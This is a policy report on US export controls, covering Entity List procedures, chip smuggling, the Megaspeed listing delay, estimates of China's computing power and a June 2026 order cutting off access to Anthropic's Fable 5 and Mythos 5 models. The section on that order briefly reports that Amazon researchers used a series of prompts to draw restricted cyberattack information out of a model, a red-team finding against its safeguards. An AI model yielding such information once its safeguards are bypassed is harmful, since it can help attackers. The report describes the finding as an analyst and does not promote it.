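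The Senate's proposal for an intelligence review of AI licences would strengthen the analysts' position. But it requires 90 days' notice, which is as long as the 1995 order sets for the whole process, so it could slow approvals greatly unless analysts began work before the exporter applied.

### Adding a company to the Entity List

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, officials can put a foreign organisation on the Entity List only if they have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. A credible report that a company bought chips for a Chinese army laboratory would probably meet this standard, but a general impression that the company was secretive would not. Officials don't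 have to show that the company broke the law, and the risk can come from circumstances outside its control, such as a government that keeps blocking inspections.

The End-User Review Committee makes the decision. Commerce chairs it, and the other members are State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The CIA and ODNI have no seats and cannot formally propose a listing. But the NSA is part of the Defense Department, and the other departments have intelligence offices, so members can bring secret reports to the committee.

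The voting rules in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* favour keeping companies on the list. A majority can add a company, but removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can block either. A tie goes to a higher committee. A department that loses a vote can also appeal upwards, eventually to the president.

The committee has to vote within 30 days after the chair circulates a proposal, unless every member agrees to wait. No deadline applies before that, so an agency may suspect a company for months or years before anyone proposes listing it.

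Each entry on the Entity List states how BIS will treat applications to supply the company. Under a "presumption of denial", officials will refuse unless the exporter gives them a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they start with no presumption of refusal. When BIS listed the Singapore company Megaspeed and six others in November 2026, it chose a presumption of denial and cited a "significant risk" of chip diversion without saying that any had taken place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

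A listing can therefore leave much trade intact. Huawei had been on the list since 2019, but documents Congress released in 2021 showed that Commerce had approved 113 licences, worth $61 billion, for its suppliers between November 2020 and April 2021. BIS treats some older telecoms technology for Huawei more leniently, which may account for part of the total.

A listed company can ask the committee in writing to remove it from the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) made that right explicit in the same rule that widened the grounds for listing. But the same committee that listed the company decides the request, and every member must agree to the removal. The reply must give the decision and say that it is final, but the procedures don't require the committee to disclose its evidence or even its reasons.

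### Checking on chips and prosecuting smugglers

An end-use check is a visit or inquiry to confirm that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be. BIS does not publish its method for choosing whom to check. An intelligence report that a company has resold its servers would be an obvious reason to visit, and so would a tip from a competitor or an order far too large for the buyer's business.

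BIS's officers abroad work openly from American embassies and consulates and need the host government's cooperation. In China, commerce ministry officials arrange the officers' visits to companies and accompany them. Even a successful visit shows only where the chips were that day. In October 2022 BIS announced that a company could go on a warning list if Beijing had not allowed a check within 60 days, and on the Entity List after another 60. China soon allowed more visits, and that December BIS took 25 Chinese companies off the warning list.

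In 2024 BIS had only around a dozen export control officers worldwide, and one in Singapore covered most of Southeast Asia, the region where American officials most suspected chip smuggling. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, complained that the bureau's budget of about $200 million was "like the cost of a few fighter jets".

It is harder to tell how much intelligence reaches the staff. BIS does not appear to publish how many of its employees have security clearances, but the call in The Cipher Brief for more clearances there suggests that in early 2025 many could not read the most relevant reports. An officer without a clearance might be told to visit a warehouse but not see the intercepted message that explained what to look for.

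BIS also has criminal investigators, who work with the Justice Department. They can use intelligence to decide which broker to investigate, but prosecutors usually convict smugglers with more ordinary evidence. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors described false shipping papers and warehouse workers who replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". Prosecutors needed no secret source in court, though the public record doesn't show whether one had helped investigators find the warehouse.

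### Why secret evidence is hard to use

| Decision | Proof required | What the affected company normally sees |
|---|---|---|
| New rule | Officials' judgement of the risk | The rule and a published explanation |
| Refused licence | Officials' judgement of the risk | A notice with general reasons |
| Entity listing | Reasonable cause, based on specific facts | A published entry with a short reason |
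| Criminal conviction | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | The evidence used at trial and any that helps the defence |

Publishing intelligence can expose the person or method that produced it. The 1985 paper on Soviet technology theft did not name the organisation that wrote it, but Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, hinted at its origin when he sent out copies. In a letter that has since been declassified, he told recipients that they "may find the graphics and style familiar" (Gates, 1985). The New York Times (1985) immediately reported that the paper drew largely on internal Soviet documents.

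Any Soviet official who read the paper would have known that somebody had leaked the commission's files. By most accounts the Soviet authorities had executed Vetrov that January, so publication could no longer endanger him. An agency with a living informant inside a Chinese chip broker would have a strong reason to say nothing, even if the broker's shipments continued.

Listing a smuggler also alerts them, because BIS publishes names, aliases and addresses. The smuggler can then change phones and set up a new company, and if the NSA was reading the old messages, it may lose track of the whole network. Officials have to decide whether stopping one buyer is worth that loss. They can also list an address without a company name, which makes it harder for a smuggler to carry on from the same office under a new name.

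BIS can also act more quietly, by sending one exporter a letter saying that it needs a licence for a particular customer or product. It can give the order orally and confirm it in writing within two working days. BIS doesn't have to publish the letter, but it may not stay secret for long. Nvidia received one in August 2022 about its sales of advanced chips to China and told investors within days.

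Courts pose a limited threat to the secrecy of an Entity List decision. Congress exempted export controls from the law that companies normally use to challenge agency decisions. In 2022, partly for that reason, a federal appeals court refused to suspend the listing of Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. In a 2014 case over a foreign-investment order, the same court ruled that Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had a right to see the unclassified evidence against it but not the classified evidence.

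Weak evidence is easier to spot when judges can review it. In 2021 the phone maker Xiaomi challenged its inclusion on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies, which, unlike the Entity List, was not exempt from this kind of court challenge. The Pentagon had relied on Xiaomi's investments in AI and fifth-generation mobile networks and on a state award to its founder. A judge blocked the restrictions, and the Pentagon soon dropped the company from the list. Some Entity List decisions may rest on equally weak evidence, but outsiders have little chance of finding out.

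Criminal trials carry a greater risk of disclosure, because defendants can demand evidence that might help them. Under a 1980 law, prosecutors can ask the judge to accept a summary in place of a secret document. If the judge decides the defence needs the original and the government refuses to hand it over, the judge can dismiss the charge. Prosecutors may therefore prefer to build the case from bank records and seized goods, which takes longer.

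CoCom's members made decisions by consensus, but its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, leaves each country to decide on its own exports. Washington now has to persuade allied governments one at a time, often with evidence that it cannot show them in full. Washington could show the Dutch prime minister an intelligence report in 2019 because he could keep it secret. Dutch officials would find it harder to defend a refused licence in their own courts if the main evidence belonged to the Americans.

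### The June 2026 control on Anthropic's models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with added safeguards against hacking. Three days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

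*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports the US government's first use of export controls to stop access to a commercial AI model already in wide use. Earlier controls had mostly covered chips and the equipment to make them.

Lutnick's letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or get them through diversion, as Freifeld (2026) reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. This wording closely follows the legal test for one of the powers he was using, so he would have needed to write something like it whether or not US intelligence had seen an attempt to use or obtain the models.

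Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. In Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic said the government had phoned at 1 p.m. and given the company 90 minutes to withdraw the models, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. An administration official said the two sides had already talked for hours that morning.

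The best-supported explanation for the order involves a test by Amazon rather than a spy's report. Amazon researchers had used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks out of the model, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials about it the day before the order. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for its views. Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

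A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that officials had acted "partly over suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed" Mythos 5, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits 'partly' due to suspicions over Chinese access* (2026). Nolan notes that Semafor could not establish what the suspicions were based on. Anthropic said the White House had never raised the suspicions with the company.

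That silence is odd, because Anthropic was keeping 30 days of customer data for Fable and could have searched it for the group. Officials may have had only a weak suspicion, or a good source that they were unwilling to reveal to a company they were in dispute with. In public, they gave other reasons. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

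Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad before the order. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put the company on a national security blacklist. Sacks denied that the dispute and the order were connected. Outsiders can't rule out a connection, because the government has not published the evidence that would show the order was justified regardless of the dispute.

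### Is using a model over the internet an export?

Lutnick's order depended on a new reading of the law. It treated access to Fable 5 as an export, even though users send questions and get answers while the model's parameters stay on the company's servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that BIS had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over a network was not an export if the customer received no underlying code or technology.

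Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill implies that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power. The government returned to a related question in its November 2026 rule on rented chips.

The order was also unusually broad. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered Canadians and Britons too. The practical argument for this breadth was that Anthropic already banned use from inside China, and the distillation campaigns had shown that Chinese companies could get round such bans with thousands of false accounts. But a Chinese user posing as an American could also have passed a nationality check. Only the total shutdown closed this route, and the order did not explicitly require it.

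On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos 5. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. He wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

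Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, had sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers. Now that the controls are gone, a court has less reason to decide whether BIS can treat a conversation with a model as an export, and the next company to receive such a letter may face the same uncertainty.

Officials can reverse a control on a hosted model in a day, because the developer only has to turn access back on. They can't recall a chip from a Chinese data centre, or a model whose parameters somebody has copied. The developer's records also show who used a hosted model and for what. Anthropic has promised to report malicious activity, and its reports could give the agencies better evidence of foreign use than end-use checks give them about chips.

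That depends on companies being willing to talk to the government. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could make AI developers less open with the government about their models. Axios similarly raised the concern that American companies might hesitate to show their most capable systems. The government has also used a less confrontational method than an export order. In June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the administration's request.

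## Why did it take two years to restrict a company suspected of diverting AI chips?

The Commerce Department took about two years to restrict Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that its investigators suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, although it restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 three days after that model's release. The investigators probably needed the first year or so to collect evidence. By late 2025 officials elsewhere in the government wanted action, and the most likely reason for the remaining delay is that Commerce's leaders did not want to anger Beijing during a trade truce.

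Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with American export controls. By 1 December 2026 nobody had announced charges, and most accounts of the dispute inside the government came from unnamed officials, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

### How the investigation began

Megaspeed started as a spin-off from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, and became one of Nvidia's larger customers. The US Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024, after monitoring for chip diversion detected suspicious activity, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). The two departments did not describe the activity.

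ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that investigators also wanted to know who owned the company. Since October 2023, American rules have required a licence to send advanced AI chips to a company whose parent is based in China, wherever the company itself is. If Megaspeed had a hidden Chinese parent, selling it chips could have broken the rules even if the chips never left Malaysia.

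In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The joint statement does not say whether the agents counted the chips or found any missing.

BIS could have proposed a listing at that point, or sent suppliers a letter requiring a licence for sales to Megaspeed. It did neither publicly. Nvidia's decision probably made the matter seem less urgent, but its no-sell list doesn't bind the server makers and distributors that also sell its chips. The government has not published how many chips Megaspeed bought before or after June 2025.

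### Nvidia's email and the move to the Justice Department

In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the Commerce agents to say that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep handling the case by the book, according to a Commerce official. The New York Times revealed the emails in November 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*.

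Some officials thought Kessler's contact with Nvidia broke government procedure and could taint the case. Justice then asked Commerce to pause its work and took over to avoid "any potential compromise" of the investigation, according to the Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). In their joint statement, the two departments said only that Justice took the lead after the June visit, and did not mention the email.

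Singapore was also investigating, and in September 2025 it asked Washington for help. It later said it had received "limited information or assistance". Singapore's police found no offence but warned Alice Huang and barred her from re-entering the country, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Inquiries continued. Breaking an American export rule is not in itself a crime in Singapore, so the police would need evidence of another offence, such as fraud. American officials may have had that evidence in a form they could not share.

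### Who knew, and when

By then the case was also about spying. American officials suspected that Alice Huang worked for the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. She had been in a relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. A spy in that position might learn about unreleased products or Nvidia's dealings with Washington, so counterintelligence officers would be interested even if Megaspeed had never diverted a chip.

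China has called the accusation "groundless". *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) reports that, as of mid-November, the Justice Department had not determined whether she was an agent. Megaspeed says she left on 30 August 2025 and that it has hired outside lawyers to investigate.

*Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that in autumn 2025, White House and intelligence officials began pressing the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and his advisers to act. Its sources said that other departments' deputies repeatedly warned Kessler about Megaspeed, and that he replied, "That's a decision for the secretary." The Times reported in October 2025 that Commerce was investigating Megaspeed, and that the company had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products in less than three years.

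In May 2026, before President Trump's trip to China, Lutnick and other senior officials received a highly classified memo that, according to Curi and Caputo's sources, set out the problems with Megaspeed. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, had overseen the drafting. The government has not released the memo.

What the president knew is less clear. Unnamed sources told reporters that Trump had heard about the suspected spy in October 2025, and that Rubio briefed him again on the way to China. Trump said in November 2026 that he "didn't hear about it" at the time of the trip.

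### Three weeks in November

On 4 November 2026 the Republican chairs of three House committees asked Jensen Huang to attend a closed briefing on the risk to national security. Curi and Caputo report that the next day the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, asked Lutnick in the White House Situation Room why Megaspeed was not on the Entity List, and that Lutnick said he would look into it. The Commerce Department denies that the conversation took place.

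Over the following days the press reported the relationship, the suspicions of spying and Nvidia's email to the agents. Jensen Huang admitted the relationship and resigned on 12 November. The next day, Bessent went on television and blamed Commerce for not blacklisting Megaspeed. Reuters' *Bessent Blames Lutnick for Not Blacklisting Nvidia Partner Megaspeed* (2026) reports that he named four agencies that had for months favoured blacklisting the company.

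BIS filed the listing on 23 November, the day Nvidia's board brought Huang back. It covers three companies in Singapore, three in Malaysia and one in Thailand. BIS said it listed the seven because of a "significant risk" that they were helping to divert advanced chips or would do so later. That is not a finding that anyone diverted chips. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba subsidiary, according to a Reuters account that Bot Mutiny cites. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips and promised to pursue all legal avenues.

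Licence applications to supply the seven face a presumption of denial. Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed*, notes that listed companies also struggle to get spare parts and updates for equipment they already have. The listing does not recover any chips that have already reached China.

### Could the other departments have outvoted Commerce?

Bessent said only Commerce had the power to restrict Megaspeed (Rogelberg, 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*). "Commerce has the pen," he said (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). Formally, though, a committee of several departments decides who goes on the Entity List, and it can add a company by majority vote.

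| Department or office | Seat on the committee | Position on listing Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Chair | Held back until November 2026 |
| State | Yes | In favour, according to Bessent |
| Defense | Yes | In favour, according to Bessent |
| Treasury | Where appropriate | In favour, according to Bessent |
| Energy | Yes | Not reported |
| US Trade Representative | No | In favour, according to Bessent |

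Commerce could not have stopped the listing just by voting against it. If Treasury took part, the departments in favour had three of the five votes. If it did not, they had at least two of the four, and a tie would have gone to a higher committee.

The obstacle therefore probably came before or after the vote. The 30-day deadline for voting starts only when the chair, a Commerce official, circulates a proposal, and Commerce also publishes the final rule. No public document shows whether another department ever submitted a formal proposal. If one did, Commerce may have delayed acting on it. If none did, Bessent's colleagues share some of the responsibility, because they complained in meetings without using the procedure they had.

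Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, proposed a law that would have made Commerce decide on Megaspeed within 30 days and restrict it in the meantime. A similar deadline for every company would prevent the chair from delaying decisions. It could also push officials to list companies on weak evidence, and an innocent company would then need a unanimous vote to get off the list.

### Why did Commerce wait?

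Care with evidence is a good explanation for the early part of the delay. Investigators did not ask Nvidia for its sales records until May 2025, and the Pentagon's defeat by Xiaomi in 2021 had shown that a hasty case can fail. But a listing does not require proof of diversion, and officials at State, Defense and the Treasury thought the case was strong enough months before November 2026. The rule cites only a risk, and Commerce could probably have cited it a year earlier.

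It seems unlikely that officials stayed quiet to avoid alerting the targets of a criminal or counterintelligence investigation. Megaspeed had known it was under investigation since agents visited its office in June 2025. Intelligence officials, who had the most to lose from exposing a spy investigation, were reportedly among those asking for action. Justice asked Commerce to pause its inquiry, but nobody has said it asked Commerce to delay the listing, and Commerce eventually listed Megaspeed while the criminal investigation was still going on.

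Nvidia's influence is harder to judge. Democrats in Congress are looking into whether the company's contacts with Commerce affected the case, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026). Commerce officials deny that Kessler intervened or told the agents to share information with Nvidia. The email seems to have helped move the case to Justice, which can bring criminal charges, so if Nvidia hoped to suppress the investigation, the approach backfired. Nvidia had also stopped selling to Megaspeed by then, so it had few direct sales left to protect, though it still had reason to worry about its reputation.

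The explanation with the best evidence is reluctance to upset Beijing. Trump said Lutnick "might have delayed" the restrictions to avoid raising tensions, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row* (2026). Curi and Caputo's sources said outright that he had delayed them for that reason. Their agreement makes the explanation more credible because Trump was defending Lutnick and the sources were attacking him.

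Reuters reported in June 2026 that the administration had also held off listing DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as national security risks, again to avoid escalating tensions with China. The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) mentions that report and adds that, before Megaspeed, Commerce had last added a company to the list in October 2025. Nvidia's lobbying would not explain why Commerce spared a memory-chip maker, and doubts about the evidence are unlikely to explain a 13-month pause that covered every company.

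The pause is consistent with US trade diplomacy at the time. At the end of October 2025 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce in their trade war, and Washington put a one-year hold on a new rule that would have extended Entity List restrictions to listed companies' majority-owned subsidiaries. China had shown that year that it could retaliate by holding back rare-earth minerals, which American manufacturers need, so Commerce had a real risk to consider. Bessent had led the American side in the trade talks and knew that risk as well as anyone, but he still wanted Megaspeed listed. He and Lutnick were also old rivals who had both wanted to run the Treasury, which is a reason to treat each side's account with some caution.

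The truce cannot explain the delay before it began. In the summer of 2025, BIS was still adding companies to the list and had already interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive. Incomplete evidence and the handover to the Justice Department are more plausible reasons for the delay in those months.

### Does the listing cover chips made in Taiwan?

The wording of the listing disappointed some people who had wanted it. Nvidia's most advanced chips come mainly from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, so they can be shipped to Malaysia without passing through the United States. American rules can still apply to a foreign-made chip if its makers used American technology. When BIS lists an AI chip buyer, it often adds a footnote to the entry making clear that the ban covers such foreign-made goods.

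BIS left that footnote out of Megaspeed's listing. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who favours tougher controls, questioned whether the listing could block sales of AI chips to the company at all. BIS rejected his reading. According to ChinaTechNews.com, BIS spokesman Thomas Wackman said it was now unlawful to export advanced chips to Megaspeed "even if the chips are produced outside the United States". A Commerce official added that separate rules on advanced computing already put all AI chips shipped abroad under BIS's authority.

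Each entry requires a licence for "all items subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. The dispute is about whether, without the footnote, those regulations cover a Taiwanese-made chip bound for Megaspeed. The answer hardly matters to Nvidia, since selling to Megaspeed would be reckless after BIS had publicly called such sales illegal. It could matter in a criminal trial of a foreign reseller, whose lawyers would ask the judge to follow the rule's text rather than a spokesman's statement.

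Commerce's answer also covers only advanced AI chips. Weaker chips and other parts made abroad may fall outside the advanced computing rules, and the footnote would probably have covered more of them. BIS could remove the doubt by adding the footnote.

### From knowing to acting

The intelligence agencies met Grabo's test for successful warning about Megaspeed by May 2026 at the latest, when the memo reached a cabinet secretary with the authority to act. Commerce took another six months to restrict the company, and did so about two weeks after the press reports began. The department seems to have responded faster to publicity than to a highly classified memo, which weakens the case that better intelligence alone would make export controls work better.

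The officials who disagreed about listing Megaspeed may have agreed about the intelligence. Two people can both think it 70 percent likely that a company is diverting chips and still disagree about listing it if one of them expects a listing to wreck a trade truce. More spying on Megaspeed would not have settled that argument, though a president could have. Trump publicly defended Lutnick's caution a week before the listing.

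The case is a poor guide to how often such delays happen, because the public learned the details only through a scandal about Nvidia's chief executive. Prosecutors have acted against other suspected smugglers, charging 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations since Trump returned to office, according to the departments' joint statement. Megaspeed may have diverted nothing, in which case the delay did little harm to security and the listing was a mistake.

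The files on the hundred or so other flagged companies would be much better evidence. For each company, Congress could compare the date an agency first raised concerns with the date anyone proposed a listing, and see whether the long waits began before or after the truce with Beijing.

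## How do estimates of China's computing power affect how strict the controls are?

Advocates of both strict and loose export controls have cited estimates of China's computing power, but these estimates have seldom decided policy. In 2025 the Trump administration pointed to Huawei's growing strength to justify selling Nvidia chips to China, while critics cited Huawei's small output to oppose the same sales. The toughest chip rule of Trump's second term came in November 2026, after a scandal and without any new public estimate.

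### Adding up China's chips

Chinese developers get compute in four ways:

available compute = home-made chips + licensed imports + smuggled chips + rented chips

In spring 2026, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, worked out this sum in H100-equivalents.

| Source of chips | Middle estimate | Range | Top of range ÷ bottom | Main evidence |
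|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-made | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 2.0 | Company reports and supply estimates |
| Licensed imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.4 | Sellers' public accounts |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 7.0 | Indictments and press investigations |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 3.0 | Tenders, press reports and a guess at unreported deals |
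| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 2.7 | |

About half of the licensed total comes from the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to stay within the American limits. Chinese customers bought roughly 1.5 million of them, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the unit measures arithmetic speed. But the H20 has very fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running finished models. The total therefore understates how much these chips help a company that mainly needs to serve users.

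Rented chips are the largest item and have the least direct evidence. ChinaTalk's analyst listed overseas data centres that Chinese companies are known to use, gave each a range, and added an allowance for unreported deals. The four largest American cloud companies would not say how much of their capacity serves Chinese firms.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated an upper limit on how much cloud computing power China could be renting. She started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracted chips in China, chips whose owners don't rent them out and chips reserved for American frontier developers, which left about 9 million. Press reports of actual Chinese deals added up to about 670,000, which she thinks is closer to the truth. China's total, including rented chips, would be about 2.5 million H100-equivalents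 with the lower figure and nearly 11 million with the upper limit.

Chinese companies seem able to use rented chips for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubted this because of the delay in sending data to and from China. The heavy traffic in a training run stays inside the data centre, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud company. The training and the Tencent deal were legal at the time.

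A companion article in ChinaTalk also arrived at 2.8 million, by estimating how many chips China would need to train and run its models. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the article's minimum was 558,000, and the larger figure assumes that the whole fleet does useful work only 20 percent of the time. At 40 percent, the same method would give 1.4 million.

A reader of the first article pointed to a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI computing power at 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025. If the official was counting 16-bit operations, that equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

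### Counting smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure combines two estimates of the same flow.

The first estimate starts with chips leaving legitimate suppliers. Indictments and press investigations describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that were diverted or went missing. About half comes from one case, in which American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. Much of the rest comes from Megaspeed, which reportedly imported 50,000 more chips than Nvidia found at its sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of those chips may have reached China. The researchers reduced the total to account for false allegations and failed shipments, then raised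 it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters had found dozens of dealers, each of which might sell from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The resulting estimate was about 700,000 chips.

The result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is assumed to be detected. The researchers assumed about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed anything from 10 to 80 percent. New cases can also change the figures a lot, as when the Supermicro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's middle estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

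In trade statistics, China reports importing Taiwanese servers worth 75 times as much as those Taiwan reports sending there, according to *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026). China records where a server was made, but Taiwan records only its first destination. A server that travels through Malaysia therefore counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures but not as an export to China in Taiwan's. Many such servers are ordinary and legal, but average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 on some routes suggest that some are AI servers.

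Nanos and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If each H100-equivalent uses 1.0 to 1.8 kilowatts, 1.5 gigawatts is 830,000 to 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which is in the upper half of Epoch AI's range for a period that ended a year earlier. The total is hard to check because SemiAnalysis shares much of its evidence only with paying customers.

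### How many chips does Huawei make?

In 2025, Jeffrey Kessler testified that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, and this became the official low figure. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei still can't match Nvidia on AI chips, says CFR report* cites a similar range. It describes the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which also uses a deliberately high case to test whether Huawei could then compete. Feith quotes a low estimate for 2026 from the Institute for Progress, measured in units of Nvidia's newer B300 chip.

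| Estimate | Year | Huawei's output | Share of rival's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | 2025 | At most 200,000 chips | Not given |
| CFR, via Tom's Hardware | 2025 | 200,000–300,000 chips | Not given |
| Council on Foreign Relations, high case | 2025 | 800,000 chips | 5% of Nvidia's |
| Council on Foreign Relations, high case | 2026 | 2 million chips | 4% of Nvidia's |
| Institute for Progress, via Feith | 2026 | 62,000–160,000 B300-equivalents | 1–2% of American output |
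| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 chips | Not given |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million chips | Under 4% of Nvidia's |

The Council's high case for 2025 matched Epoch AI's later estimate exactly. But even that many chips gave Huawei only about a twentieth of Nvidia's computing power, so the argument that Huawei was far behind held despite a large error in the number of chips.

Much of the disagreement about China's computing power comes from whether officials compare the number of chips or their total computing power. In 2026 Huawei will make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia, but Nvidia's are roughly seven times as powerful on paper, so Huawei looks like a serious competitor only by number of chips.

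Other analysts count dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, before manufacturers join them to memory. SemiAnalysis calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But Huawei lacks enough high-bandwidth memory to turn that many into finished chips. Of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026, only about 240,000 use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, half use a slower kind of memory, and the rest depend on foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year.

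### One estimate, opposite policies

| | Case for selling | Case for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei makes many chips | China will have the compute anyway, so Nvidia may as well take the revenue | China is close to catching up, so even modest sales could help it do so |
| Huawei makes few chips | Limited sales can't threaten the American lead, and they keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia | China has nowhere else to go, so refusing keeps it short |

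Supporters of chip sales to China have mostly used the first argument in the table, and opponents have mostly used the last. Jensen Huang, who wanted to sell, said that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* set out the reply from Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, that Huawei could not catch up with Nvidia. Each man's estimate suited the policy he favoured, but McGuire's is much closer to the published figures on total computing power.

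The H20 decisions show that the estimate alone did not determine how strict the controls were. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for the chip. According to Nvidia, officials cited the risk that it would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July, about a month after Kessler gave his low figure for Huawei, the administration agreed to let sales resume. David Sacks argued that the United States should not hand Huawei the whole Chinese market. Howard Lutnick said that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers using American technology. He also linked the decision to a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets, which was unrelated to how many chips Huawei could make.

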